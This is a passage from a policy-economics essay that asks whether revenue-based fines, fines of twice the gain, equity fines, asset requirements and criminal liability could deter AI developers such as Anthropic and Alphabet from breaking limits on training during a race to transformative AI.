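| Anthropic, 2026, or OpenAI at its October rate (about $50 billion) | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion | $50 billion | 3% |
| Alphabet, 2025 (about $400 billion) | $12 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion | $400 billion | 27% |

Alphabet would pay 87 times as much as Anthropic for the same violation if both fines were based on 2025 revenue. Revenue measures a company's current sales, which have little to do with what it would gain by winning the race. A percentage cap therefore threatens a large, diversified company far more than a specialised developer whose value depends almost entirely on the race.

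These are also maximums, and regulators often impose much smaller fines. In 2023, Ireland's data-protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, when the legal limit was 4%.

### Why revenue understates the gain

The first reason for the gap is that investors pay for future profits, which do not show up in revenue yet. Anthropic's offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, 30 times its likely 2026 revenue, and the $6 trillion prize is 120 times that revenue. If the invented company were also valued at 30 times its revenue, its revenue would be $10 billion a year, and the required fine of $100 billion would equal ten years of revenue.

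The second reason is that Article 101 uses turnover from the preceding financial year, while Anthropic's revenue has grown roughly tenfold each year. The next table shows what the maximum fine would have been if Article 101 had applied to Anthropic since 2024.

| Year of the fine | Revenue that year | Revenue the year before | Maximum fine | Fine as a share of that year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
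| 2024 | $386 million | $41 million | €15 million (about $17 million) | 4% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $386 million | €15 million (about $17 million) | 0.4% |
| 2026 | about $50 billion | $4.59 billion | $138 million | 0.3% |

Anthropic's 2026 revenue is about 11 times its 2025 revenue, so a fine of 3% of 2025 revenue is only about 0.3% of 2026 revenue. The required fine is 30 times 2026 revenue, or about 11,000 times the 3% fine (30 × 11 ÷ 0.03).

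The lag can also put a developer beyond a law's reach. California's SB 53 penalizes only developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. If the law had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would have owed nothing for breaking it because its 2024 revenue was too low, even though investors valued the company at $183 billion that September. A new lab that sold nothing while it worked on a single breakthrough would also escape the penalties, whatever its valuation.

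The lag might shrink if a case takes a long time. In EU competition cases, the "preceding" year is the one before the decision, not the one before the violation. If the Commission reads Article 101 the same way, a slow investigation of a growing company would raise the maximum fine. If the Commission decided the case only after the race was over, and the winner had revenue of $1 trillion a year, as in the earlier example, a 3% fine would be $30 billion. But a violator with a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of punishment would expect to pay only 6% of that, or $1.8 billion, plus a little for the cases in which it lost, compared with a gain of $300 billion from the violation.

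### The largest gain each fine could deter

A fine F deters a violation only if d × V is less than p × F, so a regulator can start from the legal maximum fine and work out the largest gain in the chance of winning that it outweighs. Assuming a 20% chance of punishment and a $6 trillion prize, the regulator can then convert that gain into a head start, using the bell-curve example with a typical gap of one year, where nine days were worth about one percentage point.

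| Maximum fine | Amount | Largest gain it could deter | Head start worth that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | $200,000 | 3 seconds |
| 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue | $138 million | $28 million | 6 minutes |
| 3% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 1 hour |
| 7% of the same revenue | $3.5 billion | $700 million | 2.5 hours |
| 20% of the same revenue | $10 billion | $2 billion | 7 hours |
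| 100% of the same revenue | $50 billion | $10 billion | a day and a half |

The last column gives only a sense of scale, because nobody can time a race to the hour, but the rules in question would impose waits of weeks or months. California's maximum fine applies to each violation, and an attorney general might find several in one episode, but the state would have to prove 1.5 million violations to reach $1.5 trillion.

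Revenue-based fines do better where inspectors are present. In a declared data centre with a 63% chance of punishment, a 20% fine on $50 billion of revenue has an expected cost of $6.3 billion. That is slightly more than the $6 billion a developer would gain by skipping a one-day safety test worth a tenth of a percentage point. But the fine would have to be set at the Digital Markets Act's rate for repeat offenders and based on current revenue. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue, the expected cost at that rate would be about $580 million.

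Fines tied to revenue would also deter better if executives thought the prize was small. An extra $50 billion of profit a year is worth $6.7 billion if it lasts only seven weeks. Raising the chance of winning it by five percentage points is worth $335 million. With a 20% chance of punishment, the fine would need to be about $1.7 billion, which is less than 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. Anyone who expects leads to stay short can therefore reasonably think the EU's existing percentages are about right. But a regulator who agrees would still have to deter executives who expect longer leads.

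### Enough for ordinary compliance

The EU's percentage fines can easily exceed the cost of complying with ordinary rules. A compliance team of 50 people at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year. Even with a 20% chance of punishment, the expected fine at 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be more than the saving from not employing the team, and at 3% of 2026 revenue it would be twelve times the saving.

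*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar result for India, where the expected loss from ignoring the data-protection law was about five times the cost of complying. It concludes that the authorities' capacity to catch violators matters more than the size of the fine. It also shows how an auditor with limited time can catch more violations. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards each year, and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time, has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three. Better tools for recognising faults, or choosing the riskiest safeguards to check, would raise the chance further without more inspections.

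That advice does not apply to the race. Even if the authorities caught and punished every violator, deterring the five-point violation would require a fine of $300 billion, or 200 times 3% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue. When the chance of punishment starts at 20%, better detection can raise the expected penalty at most fivefold, so any further increase has to come from larger fines.

The Indian example also counts reputational damage, which for an AI developer could easily exceed the fine. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If a proven violation drove all five away for a year, the company would lose roughly $12.5 billion in sales at 2026 levels, more than eight times the 3% fine. With a 20% chance of punishment, the expected cost of the fine and lost sales together would be $2.8 billion. That would keep almost any company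 from skimping on paperwork, but it is less than 1% of the gain from the five-point violation.

The American state fines probably depend on the threat to a developer's reputation to deter even paperwork violations. If the yearly audit in Illinois cost $2 million, a developer could save money by skipping it once and paying the maximum fine of $1 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028, so the fine for skipping an audit is still untested.

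### Fines of twice the gain

Under the Alternative Fines Act, an American court can fine an offender up to twice the gross gain from a crime, or twice the loss it caused to others, regardless of the offender's revenue. The Act applies only to crimes, so Congress would have to make breaking a limit on training a criminal offence before courts could fine AI developers this way.

A fine of twice the gain deters a company only if the chance of punishment is above one half. It would work in the declared data centre, where the chance is 63%. In the hidden data centre, where the chance is 20%, a company that gained $300 billion would face a $600 billion fine. Its expected penalty would be $120 billion, leaving it $180 billion ahead on average. The fine would have to be more than five times the gain to deter that company, and about fifty times the gain for small-scale research, where the chance of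 punishment is 2%. If the court also confiscated the gain, a company that was caught would lose three times the gain, so a fine of twice the gain would work at any chance above one third.

A court would also have to put a figure on the gain. The Supreme Court held in Southern Union v. United States (2012) that prosecutors seeking a criminal fine above the ordinary maximum must prove the facts behind it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt. Proving the gain is manageable when it is money saved. In the fraud case over Boeing's 737 MAX, the Justice Department put the company's gain at $243.6 million, the cost of the simulator training it had avoided, and calculated a maximum fine of twice that.

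An extra five percentage points in an unfinished race would be much harder to prove. The company would not have received any money from it, and its share price could not have reacted to a violation that investors did not know about. The Act also lets a judge refuse such a fine if working out the gain would complicate or prolong sentencing too much.

Waiting for the race to end would hardly help. If the company won, its gain would be clear, but prosecutors would have to show that it won because of the violation. If the violation had raised its chance of winning from 25% to 30%, five out of six such wins would have happened anyway.

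## Taking the whole company: the upper limit of any fine

A legislature could drop the caps and let courts impose whatever fine the formula requires, but a company can't lose more than it has. Deterring the invented company from small-scale research would take a $500 billion fine, but a court could collect only the $300 billion the company is worth.

### Judgment-proof companies

Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident and owe $100,000. That person will behave as if the bill could never exceed $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only the $100 million.

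The problem is milder when careful people owe nothing, as under negligence law. In Shavell's model, some people whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause still take proper care, because it frees them from liability. A fine for breaking a rule on training has the same advantage. The company's assets must cover G / p, but they need not cover the harm its AI might do.

The law professor Coffee (1981) calls this limit the "deterrence trap" in *No Soul to Damn*. If a company with $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime and had an 8% chance of being caught, deterring it would take a fine of $12.5 million, more than the company has. No fine can deter it unless the chance of being caught rises to at least 10%. Coffee doubted that more than a few companies could pay a fine of $100 million. Anthropic now takes in that much in about half a day, but a larger company is no easier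 to deter if its potential gain has grown in proportion.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish offenders who escape punishment from offenders who cannot pay, two problems that earlier writers tended to treat as one. A regulator can make up for a low chance of punishment with a larger fine until the fine reaches everything the company owns. Beyond that point, only a higher chance of punishment or a smaller gain from the offense will help.

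### How likely punishment has to be

If the fine equals the company's whole market value, E, the violation is a losing bet when p × E is greater than d × V, or

p > d × V / E.

For the invented company, that is $10 billion divided by $300 billion, or 3.3%.

Suppose now that the company has no other business, so that all of its value comes from the hope of winning and E = q × V. The prize cancels, leaving

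p > d / q.

If a company with a 25% chance of winning could gain five percentage points by breaking the rules, the threat of losing the whole company would deter it only if the chance of punishment were above 20%. That threshold is the same whether the prize is $600 billion or $6 trillion, so a regulator who could take the whole company would not need to know what winning was worth.

A fine fixed at the old market value still leaves the violator with what it gained. With a $6 trillion prize, the company was worth $1.5 trillion when it obeyed and $1.8 trillion after the violation, so it could in principle pay $1.5 trillion and be left with $300 billion. If the punishment takes the winnings too, the company keeps its improved chance only when it escapes punishment. It does better to obey if (1 − p) × (q + d) is less than q, or

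p > d / (q + d).

For the same company, the threshold falls to about 17%. The table gives both thresholds for a violation worth five points.

| Chance of winning (q) | Market value if the prize is $6 trillion | Fine equals market value: p must exceed | Punishment also takes the winnings: p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $3 trillion | 10% | 9% |
| 25% | $1.5 trillion | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | $300 billion | 100% | 50% |
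| 2% | $120 billion | 250% | 71% |

The company in the last row is worth $120 billion and gains $300 billion, so it would come out ahead even if it were certain to lose its whole market value. A fine limited to a company's market value cannot deter one whose added chance of winning is larger than its original chance. Taking the winnings as well would deter the company in the last row only if the chance of punishment were above 71%, and that chance was 63% in a declared data centre with resident inspectors.

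The table probably exaggerates the difference between leaders and laggards, because a laggard usually gains less from the same violation. In the bell-curve example with a typical gap of one year, a six-week head start adds 4.6 percentage points for a company with an even chance of winning and 0.6 points for a company with a 2% chance. The table's thresholds then become 9%, 15%, 26% and 31%, from the top row to the bottom. A laggard would need something more like a stolen copy of the leader's model for its gain to outweigh any possible fine.

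The chance of punishment for a hidden data centre was about 20%, which is enough to deter the favourite in the top row. The company with a 25% chance of winning is at break-even, so a smaller or later loss would tip it towards breaking the rule.

Waiting until the end of the race would do that. A company that lost would have nothing left to pay with, so it would pay a $1.5 trillion fine only in the 30% of cases in which it won. The expected penalty would be p × $450 billion, and p would have to exceed 67%. The 17% threshold for taking the whole company would not change, because that punishment grows with the winnings. But this threshold assumes that a court can still enforce its orders against a company that has just won the race.

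### Companies with something else to lose

Alphabet would have much more to lose than a company that only develops AI. Suppose its search, advertising and cloud businesses would be worth $3 trillion even if it lost the race, and a 25% chance of the $6 trillion prize adds $1.5 trillion. The five-point violation would still gain it $300 billion, but the threshold would fall from 20% to about 7%. The $1.5 trillion fine required for the hidden data centre would take a third of Alphabet's value, but the entire value of a company that only develops AI.

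This advantage depends on how much of Alphabet's other business would survive losing the race. If a rival's AI took most of Google's search users, less of the $3 trillion would be safe and Alphabet would behave more like a pure laboratory. The law also has to hold the parent company liable, or Alphabet could put its riskiest training into a subsidiary that owned little. Shavell lists "piercing the corporate veil", or making shareholders answer for their company's offences, among the remedies for judgment-proof offenders. This works if the shareholder has assets and control over the company, and a parent company usually has both.

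Debt raises the threshold, whereas a second business lowers it. If the invented company owes $300 billion, its shares are worth $160 billion, and one extra percentage point in its chance of winning is worth $8 billion to its shareholders. The threshold rises from 3.3% to 5% because the lenders already have a claim on everything the company would be worth if it lost.

### What a government could collect

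A company's market value reflects its expected future profits, most of which a government can't collect in cash. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mint. Its November share sales could bring in up to another $119.5 billion, based on figures in Khaleej Times, although some of that went to founders who were selling shares. Even if Anthropic had spent nothing since June, it would have about $250 billion, a sixth of the required fine. With a 20% chance of punishment, losing all of that cash would outweigh a gain of at most 0.8 percentage points, or about a week's head start.

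Raising the rest would be difficult. Coffee expected lenders to refuse a newly convicted company a loan to pay its fine, especially if lawsuits were likely to follow. The company could pay in instalments, but the fine would then be worth less unless the court charged high interest. It could sell new shares, but $1.5 trillion is about 16 times the most that Anthropic's IPO could raise.

Anthropic's other assets are hard to sell. It rents most of its computers, and its engineers could resign. A rival might pay a high price for its models, but a regulator that had forbidden a training run would be unlikely to want to sell the resulting model.

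Other creditors would also be ahead of the government, because in an American liquidation a purely punitive fine ranks behind ordinary creditors' claims. Anthropic's suppliers could file claims on hundreds of billions of dollars of contracts that it can't cancel. Congress could put fines first, and lenders would then charge risky developers more or watch them more closely, which might deter some violations by itself.

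The company's market value would also be falling by the time the government tried to collect, because investors would sell when they heard of the violation and customers might leave. If the company lost half its value, the government could recover at most half of what the company had been worth.

However, a fine that bankrupts a company can deter even if the government collects only a tenth of it, because the shareholders still lose everything. The bigger worry is that the damage to everyone else would make a court or a politician back down. Coffee found plenty of evidence that judges and prosecutors avoid large fines. In the price-fixing scandal among American makers of electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average company paid $16,550. From 1967 to 1970, when the maximum fine for such offences was $50,000 per count, the Justice Department recommended the maximum in fewer than a third of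 the cases it won.

Coffee also describes how a company might resist a severe fine. The company warns that it may have to close plants, and unions, newspapers and members of Congress then plead with the court. Anthropic could find powerful allies in Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which are all counting on its payments.

### Asking for the money in advance

A regulator could require a developer to show it can pay before it trains anything. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve decisions about whether to start a risky activity and how much care to take, but may also shut out people with few assets who ought to be allowed to take part. In his earlier paper, he imagines a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage, but with such a low probability that the expected loss is $100,000. An owner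 who could pay that much for the risk might still fail a $2 million asset test.

In a race, this drawback could be an advantage, because the companies that failed the test would often be the laggards, which fines deter least. But a requirement large enough to cover the invented company's $100 billion fine would leave only a few giants in the race, and a start-up with a safer approach could not join them.

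Compulsory insurance is less promising. Insurers often refuse to cover fines, and Mint reports that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe could be too costly to insure. Shavell found that when insurers cannot see how careful their customers are, full insurance removes the reason to be careful. An insurer would have to know what was happening in a developer's data centres, which the regulator is already struggling to find out.

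### Fines paid in new shares

Coffee proposed that convicted companies should pay severe fines in new shares instead of cash. The court would calculate the fine in the usual way and order the company to issue shares of that value to a fund for victims of crime, which could sell them. If the company had nine million shares and the fine was a tenth of its value, it would issue one million more. The old shareholders would then own 90% of a company that still had all its cash, so the fine would not force it to dismiss workers or default on loans.

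Fines paid in shares suit AI mainly because the value of a share includes profits the company has not made yet. Coffee had in mind young companies with high share prices and little cash, as most frontier developers have been at some stage. The invented company could pay its $100 billion fine by issuing one new share for every two old ones.

Issuing new shares to pay an equity fine lowers the value of every share, including the new ones, and this matters when the fine is very large. If a court valued the new shares at the old price, a fine equal to the company's whole market value would double the number of shares and take only half the company. To take a fraction s of the company, the court has to order s / (1 − s) new shares for each old one.

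For the company with a 25% chance of winning and a five-point violation, the fraction taken has to exceed 17% divided by p. In a declared data centre, taking a little over a quarter of the company would be enough. In a hidden one, the government would need to take 83%, or five new shares for every old one. These fractions stay the same if the case ends after the race, because the government's shares rise in value if the company wins.

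Coffee expected equity fines to influence managers as well. The managers' share options would lose value, and a large block of shares in the hands of the fund could help an outsider take over the company and replace them. He suggested raising the fine with each conviction, for instance from 1% of the shares to 5% and then 20%. Investors would pay less for shares in companies that seemed likely to offend, so those companies would bear part of the punishment before committing any crime.

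Some economists would object that equity fines save no jobs, because a company that has paid a cash fine still has every reason to keep workers who bring in more than they cost. Coffee replies that companies tend to cut costs in a crisis and that lenders pull back after a conviction. His reply is convincing for a trillion-dollar cash fine, which would leave a developer unable to pay for its computers.

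He also considers the objection that equity fines would deprive risky industries of capital, and answers that companies rarely raised money by selling shares. That was true when he wrote, but frontier developers have raised most of their money from investors, so the threat of equity fines would make training more expensive across the field. A legislator who wanted to slow the race might consider that an advantage.

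States can already revoke a company's charter, a much harsher measure, as Coffee points out to critics who would call the idea unconstitutional or a step towards nationalisation. Government shareholdings are also less unusual than they were. In August 2025, the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies.

An equity fine also leaves the violator with its cash, its computers and its head start, so it does nothing to stop a dangerous project. A government that owned 83% of a developer would profit if that developer won the race, which might make the government lenient about the next violation. Coffee wanted an independent trustee to manage the shares. A trustee could sell them, but finding buyers for more than $1 trillion of shares could take years.

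### Founders who keep control

The people who would lose most from a fine often have little say in the violation. Anthropic's filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Each founder also has 1.6% of the votes through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the founders control about 61% of the votes while owning about 10% of the company. Outside investors would therefore bear about 90% of any fine for an offence they could not have prevented.

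A small stake does not by itself make founders harder to deter. Founders who own 10% of a $1.5 trillion company would gain $30 billion from the five-point violation and could lose $150 billion, so the threshold is 20% for them too.

The threshold for p rises if they value control of the winner for its own sake. Suppose being in charge of the company that builds transformative AI is worth as much to them as their $600 billion share of the prize. The violation then gains them $60 billion. If a fine takes all their shares but leaves them in charge, they lose only $150 billion, and p has to exceed 40%. If they lose control as well, the threshold returns to 20%.

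Coffee's equity fine would leave Anthropic's founders in charge, because the Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many other shares exist. A takeover wouldn't threaten them either. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that public investors can't bypass the managers or the trust that appoints most directors, even if they all want to sell the company. To make the founders fear losing Anthropic, a court would have to take the Class F share too.

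A fine on the company also wouldn't take the money its founders have already made by selling shares. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the IPO, worth $280 million at the offer price. That was just over 1% of their holdings, but as founders sell more shares, control becomes a larger part of what they still have at stake.

### Punishing the people who decide

The main argument for punishing individuals is that the threat of prison isn't limited by a person's wealth. Shavell includes criminal liability among his remedies for that reason, although he notes that it is costly for society. Coffee argues that managers usually gain much less from a crime than their company does, so a smaller threat should be enough to deter them.

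One of Anthropic's founders held shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The five-point violation would raise their value by a fifth, or $4 billion. A company that cares only about its average outcome might accept a 20% chance of ruin for that kind of return. Few people with $20 billion would accept the same chance of years in prison for another $4 billion, because the extra money would hardly change their lives.

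Employees, however, can be under pressure to break the law. Coffee imagines a manager who regards a conviction as three times as bad as dismissal. If breaking the law carries a 25% chance of conviction and refusing carries a 75% chance of dismissal, the two threats are equal, and a slightly higher chance of dismissal makes the crime the safer choice. If the law punished only individuals, a company could keep demanding results and replace whoever was caught. Coffee therefore wants prosecutors to pursue both the company and the people responsible. Prosecutors can use much of the same evidence against both, and defendants have a reason to testify against each other.

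Coffee thought most corporate crime came from lower and middle managers, while senior executives took care not to know the details. But a large forbidden training run would cost so much that a senior executive would have to approve it. A small team that used a new model to help develop its successor a few weeks early would be closer to the crimes he had in mind, because the executives could say they had only set a deadline.

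Convicting anyone would also be harder than fining the company, because prosecutors would usually have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person knew about the violation and meant it to happen. If the chance of prison were only 5%, the founder in the example would be weighing that against $4 billion. Founders might also misjudge the odds. Coffee cites role-playing experiments in which business people took more risks in small groups than alone, perhaps because groups are more optimistic. Seven founders with one vote each would be deciding as a small group.

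The threat of prison may least deter the executives who care most about the race. An executive who believes that a careless rival or an authoritarian state would otherwise build transformative AI first might accept the risk of prison to prevent that. Executives might also expect the government to drop the case if it needed their company's AI, and an American president can pardon anyone convicted of a federal crime.
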